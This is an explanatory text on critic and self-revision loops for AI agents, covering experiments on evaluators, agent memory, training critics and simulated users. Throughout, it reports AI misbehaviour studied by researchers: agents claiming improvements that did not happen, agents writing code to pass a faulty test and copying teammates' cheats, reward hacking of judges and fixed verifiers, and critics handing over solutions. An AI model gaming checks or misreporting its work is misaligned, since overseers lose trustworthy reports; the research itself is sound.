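In one experiment, an agent edited a website's sign-up pages to get more visitors to register. After each edit, a simulator calculated the number of registrations from four features of the site: whether the page had a clear sign-up button, how large the button was, how many steps the process had and how much text it contained. An evaluator then accepted the new version or restored the last accepted one. Before every run, the researchers checked that the agent could not reach the simulator.

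Park and Choi compared three evaluators. The first relied on the agent's own claim that it had improved the site. The second was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was instructed to reject any edit that lacked evidence. The third was an external check that accepted an edit only if simulated registrations rose. They tested each evaluator in three runs of six edits, starting from a site with about 33 registrations.

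| Evaluator | Unhelpful edits accepted | Helpful edits accepted | Registrations, best version → final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 95.0 → 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 → 86.7 |
| External check | 0% | 100% | 113.0 → 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement after all 54 edits, but 56% of them brought none. In one run, the loop logged six improvements in a row, but registrations rose only over the first three rounds. In those rounds, the agent removed steps from the form and rewrote the page around a clear button, and registrations climbed from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email box and a testimonial. Each addition seemed sensible, but each lowered registrations, which ended at 91.

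The external check scored perfectly by definition, because it used the same simulator that measured success. The stronger model's failure is more informative. When Park and Choi gave the same model a second task in which the requirements were visible, such as a form with exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text, it accepted no unhelpful edits. It could judge the work well once it had the relevant information, but on the first task nothing in the files showed how visitors would react. The agent's own claims were no more useful on the second task than on the first.

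The external check helped mainly by blocking bad versions. When Park and Choi withheld the registration figures and told the agent only whether they had accepted its edit, the final result averaged 110, close to the 113 with full figures. In the recurrence, the check sets the disruption rate to zero, so the accepted version can only stay the same or improve.

This was a pilot with three runs per condition, and the size of the effect depends on how the researchers programmed the simulated visitors. The external check also used a narrow measure of success. In one case, the agent removed the email confirmation step and registrations rose. The stronger model had rejected this edit because it would produce unverified accounts, and a real business might well agree with that decision.

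Park and Choi began the work after watching a real service run such a loop for 61 rounds over six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, mostly for producing new analysis, while visits, registrations and payments stayed flat or at zero. After the operators switched to an external check on those figures, the agent soon began releasing changes to the service instead of writing about it. This single case had no comparison, so it can't show that the check caused the change, but it is consistent with the controlled results.

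### How a wrong lesson spreads

Restoring an earlier version of a website undoes a bad edit, but a bad lesson stays in the agent's memory and can affect otherwise unrelated tasks. Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store records of past work and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. Agents tend to follow these examples closely, so an error in a stored record spreads to similar tasks. Records of those tasks may then be stored as further examples.

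The same study found a second problem, called misaligned experience replay, in which some records resemble the new task but are poor guides to it. The proposed remedy is to delete records that the agent rarely retrieves and records that have led to poor results when used as examples. Identifying records that led to poor results requires a reliable measure of results. If a critic accepted bad work, the agent would keep the wrong records.

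Deleting a mistaken rule from an agent's memory may not permanently correct the agent. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which an agent draws a general rule from its experience, acts on it, and then draws new rules from the resulting runs. An airline agent might wrongly conclude that a family emergency is a ground for cancelling a ticket. It would then cancel more tickets, and because the tool accepts these calls, its records would show the cancellations as successful. If someone then deleted the rule, the agent could learn it again from those records.

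Wang and colleagues propose storing only what happened in each run and its outcome. The agent works out fresh guidance from these records for each new task and does not save it, so a mistaken rule does not become permanent. Across several benchmarks and models, this design had the highest success rate on new tasks and used the fewest model calls on average among the memory designs they compared. It would not fully protect the airline, though, because the wrongful cancellations would still be recorded as successes unless someone had checked them against the policy.

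### Raising the score without improving the work

Repeated revision also gives an agent many chances to discover what its critic rewards. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a better score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing better work. Reward hacking can happen without any training, as Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using an early loop in which one model both wrote and judged essays.

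In one experiment, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. A judge model scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Three trained annotators also rated each version using the same criteria, without seeing the other versions of that essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. When Pan and colleagues gave the same judge single essays without the conversation that produced them, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. The model could therefore assess an essay reasonably well, and something about the shared loop distorted its scores.

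The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, and more so when both saw three instead of one. When one saw more drafts than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a writer and judge built on the same model, and shown the same conversation, come to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem. Both models are now old, so the study is better evidence that the effect can occur than of how strong it is today.

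A critic can also judge a behavior correctly and still fail to stop it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong output, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated.

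Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. An automatic check labeled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and chose the label. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so almost every cheat in the record was labeled "rejected". But the record still contained a working example of each cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it (34%) cheated.

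Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate still reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid gives two explanations, which may both be right: an accepted cheat signals that the team tolerates cheating, and any visible cheat shows how to do it. Rejecting a cheat removes the signal that cheating is tolerated, but agents can still see how it was done. Vaid did not test the obvious remedy of deleting rejected cheats from the record.

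The result is also relevant to single-agent loops, because many of them keep earlier attempts in the prompt. When the record showed an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it. On a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a new session removed most of the effect.

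An early warning worked better than a late one. When the cheat had no label and an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated. When the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same message. Models also differed greatly, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so rates may be very different for other models and other kinds of work.

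### A loop that solved research problems

Repeated revision has worked well in mathematics. Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model, writes a proof, checks it, revises it and checks it again. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia tackled four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help. Aletheia also solved six of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published.

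The loop has separate roles for generating, verifying and revising a proof. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the checking covers both the logic and the calculations. Aletheia searches the web to confirm that the theorems it cites exist, and uses outside programs to check complicated expressions. These checks catch invented references and wrong calculations that a model relying on its memory might miss.

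The task also suits a loop because a proof contains much of what a critic needs to check it, as did the logic puzzles on which a second look helped most. A failed draft does no harm, since Aletheia can discard it and try again. By contrast, the text of the sign-up pages did not show whether an edit worked, and a failed attempt in the airline case affects a customer.

Aletheia's results do not show how much the loop added to an already strong model, but a related system offers better evidence. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes a procedure of repeated checking and refinement that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models did far worse without the procedure.

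A proof in ordinary language can contain a gap that its author and critic both miss. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of agents such as Aletheia, especially when they judge their own long proofs. Its remedy is to make the critic restate the proof step by step in a fixed structure. The paper found that the attempt alone exposed hidden flaws, even when nobody checked that the critic had followed the structure perfectly.

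Later systems separate the roles further. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. The second step should lower the disruption rate, because a false objection no longer leads straight to a revision. In Danus, also described there, a group of agents shares a network of verified facts, so their later work builds on results that have passed a check. This gives some protection against the spread of wrong lessons.

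### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, as in Self-Refine. Early rounds tend to help most, and the recurrence gives one reason: each round closes the same fraction of the remaining distance. In the example that starts at 40%, the first three rounds add 4.0, 3.4 and 2.9 points. A developer can stop when the next gain is too small to justify another round.

A developer can use Liu and Meng's rule to decide whether to start the loop at all. To apply it, the developer measures both rates on a sample of tasks with known results and compares them with the current accuracy. But the rule applies to a whole set of tasks, so it can't identify which individual answers need another round.

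For an individual answer, most loops stop when the critic accepts it. This leads to a different end point from revising every answer again and again. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $s$, and the critic accepts a correct attempt with probability $u$ and a wrong one with probability $v$. If the agent keeps making fresh attempts until one passes, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

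$$\frac{s\,u}{s\,u + (1-s)\,v}.$$

With $s$ at 60%, $u$ at 90% and $v$ at 30%, the result is 82%. More rounds do not lower this figure, because the loop ends when the critic accepts an answer. If the critic accepts everything, as happened in Park and Choi's test when the agent's own claims served as the critic, the result is $s$. The formula assumes that wrong attempts do not become more convincing over repeated rounds. The essays suggest that they can. If so, $v$ rises with each round, and an answer accepted after many rejections is less trustworthy.

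Some systems check whether the revisions have settled. *CyberCorrect* (2026) borrows from control engineering, the study of systems that adjust themselves using feedback, such as thermostats. One component records the type, severity and location of each suspected error, and another uses this record to decide whether to stop. The method also checks for overshoot, where a correction damages something that was right. The detector that produces the error record has no access to the correct answer, so the loop can settle on a wrong answer that the detector misses.

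Asking the model for more information to decide when to stop can itself reduce accuracy. Liu and Meng tested a method called adaptive self-consistency, which stopped harmful revisions, but asking the model to state its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

A loop also doesn't have to return its last version. If an outside measurement can rank the versions, as in Park and Choi's test, the system can keep the best one so far and discard each revision that fails to beat it. Stopping too late then wastes computation but does not damage the result. The rule can still prevent a better result, because some improvements require first making the work temporarily worse, such as reorganizing a program before adding a feature.

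## Training critics and training agents to use criticism

Good stopping rules limit the damage a loop can do, but they don't make a critic's advice more useful or an agent better at following it. Better prompts don't always do so either. For example, Vasudev and colleagues' critic predicted failure accurately but lowered most agents' scores.

### Advice that does not help

In *A-ProS* (2026), after GPT-5 failed a competition programming problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a hint and stated its confidence in it. Only 9.6% of the 425 hints led to a correct next attempt. The stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by about 37 percentage points on average, so it was a poor guide to which hints to send.

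Those hints may have been bad, but even good hints can fail to help. Kamoi and colleagues had concluded that models were much better at using feedback than at producing it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use good feedback. A model had up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the solution.

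Scores rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below what full use of the feedback would have achieved. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options. Another model reviewed the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got wrong. Across four sets of questions, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback. The researchers call the failure to use good feedback "feedback resistance", but the label also covers a model that understands the advice and can't carry it out.

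The model did better when it was forced to give an answer it had not tried before, but this did not close the gap. Jiang and colleagues suggest training as the next step.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a milder problem. A large model fixed the issue in its response in 89% of cases when it received feedback, compared with 70% when it had to find the issue itself. Feedback raised a small model's rate from 26% to 53%, a larger gain, but the model still failed almost half the time.

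An agent can also follow a critic's advice too closely. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes a search task in which the agent had already found the title it needed when an untrained critic told it to check a co-author's links to Stanford. The agent used the rest of its budget on that check and never gave a valid answer.

Developers can train the critic to give advice that improves the agent's output, or train the agent to revise its output well when asked to recheck it. They can also train the agent on criticism so that it doesn't need a critic while it works.

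### Rewarding advice by its results

Polezhaev and colleagues trained their critics with a method called Caddie. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The critic and the agent both start as Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but only the critic changes. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent starts a task, and the system cuts the trajectory at a random step, no later than the tenth.
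2. The critic reads the trajectory so far and writes 16 alternative critiques, each with an analysis and advice for the next steps.
3. The system makes 16 copies of the situation, adds one critique to each, and lets the unchanged agent continue to the end.
4. Each critique earns a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.
5. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like the successful ones.

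The strength of the push for critique $i$ depends on how its reward $R_i$ compares with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four of the 16 runs succeed, each successful critique scores about +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all the runs end the same way, the system discards them, because they contain no information about which advice was better.

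This method doesn't require people to label steps as right or wrong or to write example critiques. One run is a noisy test of a critique, but averaging five runs per critique gave final results similar to using one, so the noise seems to even out over training.

The standard reward compares critiques only with each other, not with giving no critique, so the critic does not learn when a run needs no advice. Caddie lets the agent decide when to get advice by calling the critic as a tool, up to three times per task. The agent usually calls it only once and cannot ask it a specific question. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried comparing critiques with runs that had no advice, but they tracked the variants on only 20 tasks, too few to rank them.

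The main tests used ALFWorld and MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages.

| Success rate of Qwen3-4B (%) | MuSiQue, 20 supplied passages | MuSiQue, searching Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B as critic | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Untrained Kimi K3 (a much larger model) as critic | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
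| Critic trained with Caddie | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

Comparing the Qwen3-4B critic before and after training isolates what training added. In ALFWorld, it added almost 30 points, even though the critic had trained on only three of the six task types. With Wikipedia, the trained critic's lead over Kimi K3 was within the margin of error.

Small changes in timing had large effects. In one MuSiQue test, the agent scored 17.8% when advice always arrived at step three and 30.9% when it arrived at step four. Letting the agent choose when to get advice removes the need to find the best step for each task, but it can lower scores. Limited to one call, the larger Qwen3.8-27B scored 19.1% when it chose the step itself and 25.9% when advice always came at step four.

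Training the agent was slightly better than giving the original agent a trained critic. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, the retrained agent scored 49.7% alone. The old critic raised this only to 51.7%, but a new critic trained with the retrained agent raised it to 63.6%. A critic may therefore need retraining when the agent's typical mistakes change. But with Wikipedia instead of supplied passages, the old critic did about as well as the new one.

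### Advice for other agents and other tasks

The MuSiQue critics also helped three larger agents they had never trained with. Scores rose by 9 to 13 points with supplied passages and by 1 to 6 points with Wikipedia. With supplied passages, Kimi K3 scored 38.6% alone, 30.2% with an untrained copy of itself as critic, and 51.0% with the small trained critic.

Polezhaev and colleagues then used the same critics on customer service tasks from τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on DeepDive, a set of hard web-search questions. The critic trained with Wikipedia raised the average score in all six combinations of agent and task. Qwen3.8-27B improved from 50.3% to 58.1% on retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on airline tasks. The airline result is weak evidence because it reflects only six more successes in 160 runs of 20 tasks. The critic trained with supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's DeepDive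 score from 48.8% to 44.5%, so transfer depended on how the critic was trained.

On DeepDive, the smaller agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and advice to search for something specific helped it most. The larger agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and benefited most from advice to commit to that answer.

In maths, after a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to copy instead of critiquing its work. A correct solution that the agent always copies earns the highest possible reward, so training favors it over general advice. This may raise the score, but the critic learns to solve the problem itself, which is unlikely to help a stronger agent. This shortcut is harder in tasks that require new information from the environment, though even in customer service the critic sometimes wrote out the exact tool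 call.

Rewarding outcomes can also reinforce vague advice that happened to come before a success. To avoid this, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which uses a weak model's critiques to train a stronger model, keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

### Models that learned to change nothing

In early attempts to train models to revise their answers, the models took a different shortcut. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer maths problems, then told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct the answer if necessary. They compared several ways of training it to do this. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

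| Training | First → second answer correct (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 → 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4 → 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 → 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus examples of keeping right answers | 55.0 → 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 → 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

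When the training data included examples of keeping right answers, the model neither fixed nor spoiled any answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to similar behavior. On the training problems, a model can get full reward either by improving its first answer or by answering correctly the first time and leaving the answer unchanged. The second strategy is easier to learn.

As the model trained on a fixed collection of mistakes, it became better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own, because its own mistakes had changed.

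SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues developed, addresses both problems in two stages. The model always trains on answers it has just produced. In the first stage, it earns rewards only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed by improving the first answer. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus of

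$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Fixing an answer earns extra, spoiling one costs extra, and leaving it alone earns nothing extra. Without the first stage, the gain between answers fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points; without the bonus, it fell to 2.6.

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe training changed the effect of self-correction on accuracy from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The disruption rate fell from 30% to about 2%, and the recovery rate rose from roughly 10% to 14.5%. If the new rates held over many rounds, accuracy would approach 86%, compared with 24% at the old rates. But SCoRe trained the model for only one correction, so later rounds may work less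 well.

One round of correction also made better use of extra computation than sampling more answers. A majority vote over 32 answers per problem added 7.4 points, while producing 16 answers, correcting each once and then voting added 10.5.

For programming, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. Its score rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, mostly because it fixed more wrong programs. HumanEval was a new test for the model, but both benchmarks consist of short Python functions. A model trained on a fixed set of program pairs was almost as good as SCoRe at repairing another model's code, but it made its own HumanEval programs worse. An agent that follows someone else's corrections well may still be bad at correcting itself.

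### Learning from written critiques

An agent can also learn from criticism before deployment. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining a mistake teaches an agent more than just showing it the right action. In their method, CAFT, an agent first attempts each training task 16 times. A reviewer model then reads every step along with information the agent never had, including the correct actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions.

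For customer service, the reviewer's prompt lists errors to watch for, such as changing the wrong reservation, breaking the fare rules, or cancelling a booking without the required confirmation in the airline domain, and returning an undelivered order in retail. The reviewer flags only errors that affect the outcome. For each one, it writes a sentence in the agent's voice about what was wrong, followed by the correct action. In the ticket case, it might write, "I called the cancellation tool although the booking met none of the four grounds", and then a message refusing the request.

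Each training example includes the agent's wrong action and a message that a coach has flagged it. The agent learns to produce the critique and the correct action. It also trains on steps it got right, with a tenth of the weight. After training, the agent works without the coach or the critiques.

Zeng and colleagues tested four models on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench and on WebShop. Gemma 4 31B was the reviewer throughout, including for its own trajectories.

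| Success rate (%) | Before training | Corrected actions alone | Critiques alone | Critiques and corrected actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
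| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Adding critiques to the corrected actions helped in all eight cases, by 8.4 points on average. The 27-point gain for Nemotron on WebShop accounts for about 40% of the total gain; without it, the average is 5.6. Critiques alone also beat corrected actions alone every time. In another version, the agent saw its mistake but learned only the correct action. This did about as well as corrected actions alone in most cases, so the benefit came mainly from the explanation rather than from seeing the mistake.

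The explanations were much less useful when the reviewer lacked the privileged information, and success on τ²-Bench fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller models. For the two small Gemma models, success was lower than with corrected actions alone from an informed reviewer. Replacing the detailed reviewing instructions with minimal ones generally did less harm. Gemma 4 31B also improved from reviewing itself, by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop, so a reviewer with better evidence can teach an agent even if it is not a stronger model.

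Training agents to copy the reviewer's own successful runs was less reliable than training them with critiques of their own runs, which address the situations they get into. On τ²-Bench, copying worked slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma models and worse for Nemotron. On WebShop, it cut the smaller models' scores to between 15% and 19%, below their scores before training. They learned to search as the reviewer did but not when to stop, and kept looking at products until they ran out of turns.

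All the test tasks were new, but they came from the same shops and airline and retail domains as the training tasks, so the results don't show whether the lessons carry over to other kinds of work. On τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B also played the customer and judged some of the answers, so agents may have learned partly to suit that model. Training simulated users on human behavior could reduce this risk.

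A further experiment used reinforcement learning to train three versions of Nemotron on τ²-Bench: the original, the CAFT version, and one that had copied the reviewer. After this training, the CAFT version scored about 5 points higher on held-out tasks than the other two. The version that had copied the reviewer earned higher rewards than the original during training, but this advantage disappeared on the held-out tasks.

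### Practising recovery

CAFT teaches an agent what it should have done instead of a mistake, but an agent may also need to learn how to continue after making one. Li and Cai (2026) found in *ReflectPO* that Qwen3-8B made an error in 84% of its runs on two tests of tool use and later repaired only 19% of the erroneous steps. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied repaired about half of theirs, but the tasks and judges were different.

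ReflectPO finds places in an agent's own trajectories where the agent can practise recovering from mistakes. It runs the same task several times and looks for points where identical histories branch into different actions with different results. At each of these points, a stronger model compares the worst run with a better one and writes a hint. The system restores the environment to a point after the mistake, and the agent tries to recover using the hint. ReflectPO also looks for loops, where the agent repeats the same actions and gets the same results, and creates a hint for getting out of them.

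The agent earns credit according to how much the recovery improved on the original run:

$$\hat{A}^{\text{rec}} = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tilde r - r_0}{\sigma},\,-1,\,1\right),$$

where $r_0$ and $\tilde r$ are the final rewards before and after recovery, $\sigma$ puts the difference on a common scale, and "clip" limits it to between −1 and 1. A failed recovery from a failed run earns nothing. Before updating the model, the system removes the hint from the record, so the agent learns to take the recovery steps without one.

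The branches also help assign credit for ordinary actions. For example, if half of the runs that reach a certain point succeed, but every run that checks the customer's record next succeeds, checking the record gets a credit of 0.5 before scaling.

ReflectPO raised the overall score across the two tests from 33.2% to 36.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 39.6% to 45.4% for Qwen3-8B. Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, reached 35.1% and 41.3%. About half of ReflectPO's 4-point lead on the larger model came from better credit for ordinary actions, and the other half came from the recovery practice.

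With ReflectPO, the agent repaired a share of its errors only 2.5 points higher than with Reinforce++, which had barely changed the original rate. It still left roughly four in five errors unrepaired, and much of its higher score probably came from making fewer errors. The tests used different environments from the training data, so the results are some evidence of transfer to new tasks. But the gains were uneven, and the larger model did no better than before on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks. Another agent cannot directly use what the model learned, because it is stored in the model's weights.

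A developer who can't change an agent's weights can keep the corrections as text instead. *NLPG* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic that traces each failure to the part of the agent responsible, such as the search step, and writes a short instruction for that part. The system adopts new instructions only if they pass a check on held-out tasks, which gives some protection against wrong lessons building up in an agent's memory. With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 59.0 points across three benchmarks, compared with 51.1 for GEPA, another method that improves prompts without retraining.

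### Training the verifier and the prover together

Using a critic's score as the reward for training an agent can also lead to reward hacking. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a fixed critic's score for the model's answers rose from about 3 to over 80, while the share of correct answers fell from 78% to 0%. A better fixed critic did not prevent the collapse. Updating the critic after every training step, on the model's current answers, kept its scores realistic. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also updates the critic alongside the agent, but its critic gives written advice.

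Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier and a proof writer in alternation. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score $s$, with a reward of

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

for a prediction of $s'$. This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults.

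To discourage the verifier from inventing faults, the researchers trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in a review exist and justify the score. It learned from reviews that mathematicians had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so invented faults lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier also assigned those quality grades, so they are not an independent measure.

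The proof writer had a related weakness. When it judged its own proof, it tended to declare it correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made it write a self-assessment after each proof and rewarded both:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}.$$

The first term is the verifier's score for the proof. The second is high only if the self-assessment matches that score and the meta-verifier finds its reasons sound. A proof in the wrong format earns no reward. A writer that produces a worthless proof can earn 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, but earns 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. Its best strategy is to find and fix the faults before finishing.

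As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the proofs that were hard to check became new training data for the verifier. To label them, the system produced many independent reviews of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault several times. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported fault survived, it received a 1. The researchers discarded the unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

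In the hardest tests, the final model wrote 64 proofs per problem, reviewed each 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own verifier. The results combine the effects of training and a great deal of computation. They are evidence of transfer to new competition problems, but not to other subjects or to a different proof writer.

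When the model failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof. A user would then at least know not to trust the proof. An agent that had only learned to satisfy its critic could not give the user that warning.

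## Critics that check simulated users

Language models played the customers in many of the experiments so far, and an agent that trains with them may learn to suit a model instead of the people it will serve. Researchers accept this risk because real users are hard to get. Measuring consistency on τ-bench requires someone to repeat the same conversation many times. A company can compare two recommenders on live customers, but such tests are slow and costly. Records of past behavior are cheaper, but they show only how people reacted to the items they saw.

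Whether a simulated user is faithful depends on its purpose. To test an agent fairly, a simulated customer has to follow its script by asking for what the task specifies, giving the right details and inventing nothing. To forecast what people will do, a simulated user has to make the choices that people make, including careless ones. These aims can conflict because real customers often forget to mention important details, and a simulated customer that does the same breaks its script.

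Researchers often score choices with F1, the harmonic mean $2PR/(P+R)$ of precision $P$ (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the true cases that it finds). They score ranked lists with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which adds up the items' relevance, with less weight for items lower down, and divides by the total for the best possible order. NDCG@10 covers the top ten places. In the usual version, a list with one relevant item scores 1 if that item is first and 0.5 if it is third.

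### Checking a guess against the recorded reaction

An early design with a critic came from Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RAH! & RecSys-Assistant-Human*. RAH places an assistant between a user and a recommender. The assistant learns the user's taste and can then react to items on the user's behalf. It consists of several components that all run on GPT-4, and three of them form a loop:

1. Learn reads a description of an item and the user's reaction to it. It considers why some people might like the item and others might not, then proposes likes or dislikes for the user's taste profile.
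2. Act receives the profile and the item, but not the reaction. It imagines what the user would think and write about the item, and predicts "like" or "dislike".
3. Critic compares the prediction with the recorded reaction. If they differ, it explains what may have gone wrong.
4. Learn uses the explanation to propose a better profile, and the loop repeats until the prediction is right.

Another component, Reflect, periodically merges duplicate entries in the growing profile and splits conflicting entries into more specific ones that may no longer conflict. If a conflict remains, Reflect asks the user about it.

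In one of the paper's examples, a parent dislikes the film *The Incredibles* because it is too dark for children and too childish for adults. If Learn had recorded only that this user likes family films, Act would probably have predicted "like", and the critic would have caught the mismatch. The profile in the example also lists dark themes, violence and childishness as dislikes. Using this profile, the assistant forwards a recommendation for *Coco* and rejects a Batman film. It is unsure about *Iron Man*, so it shows the user the film and learns from the reaction.

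This critic can check against the true answer because a recommender has a record of what its users liked. Most deployed agents have no such answer available. The record doesn't show why a user reacted that way, so the critic has to infer the reason unless the user left a comment.

A profile can also pass the check by being too narrow. "Dislikes *The Incredibles*" predicts the recorded reaction perfectly but is useless for any other film. Shu and colleagues therefore tested the profiles on new items. For each of 1,000 Amazon customers, they split the history of films, books and video games into thirds. The assistants learned from one third and predicted the reactions in another. Adding either the critic or Reflect to Learn raised F1, and adding both raised it further.

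So the corrections carried over to items the critic had not seen. But the critic also gave Learn extra attempts. The experiment had no version in which Learn tried again without an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanations helped.

The researchers then added the assistants' predictions to the training data for seven recommenders and tested the recommenders on the last third of each history. All seven improved in every domain. For LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items, NDCG@10 on the mixed domains rose from 0.340 to 0.406.

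The experiment can't separate the critic's contribution to that gain from the rest of the assistant's, because no recommender was trained on predictions made without the critic. The assistants also reacted to items that these customers had really bought or reviewed, and the recommenders in the comparison did not receive those items. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning which items the customers had picked, regardless of what the assistants predicted about them.

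### Questioning a choice before making it

When a simulated user browses new pages, its reactions can't be checked against recorded ones. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) uses past records to decide who the simulated user should be, then has the model critique its own choices.

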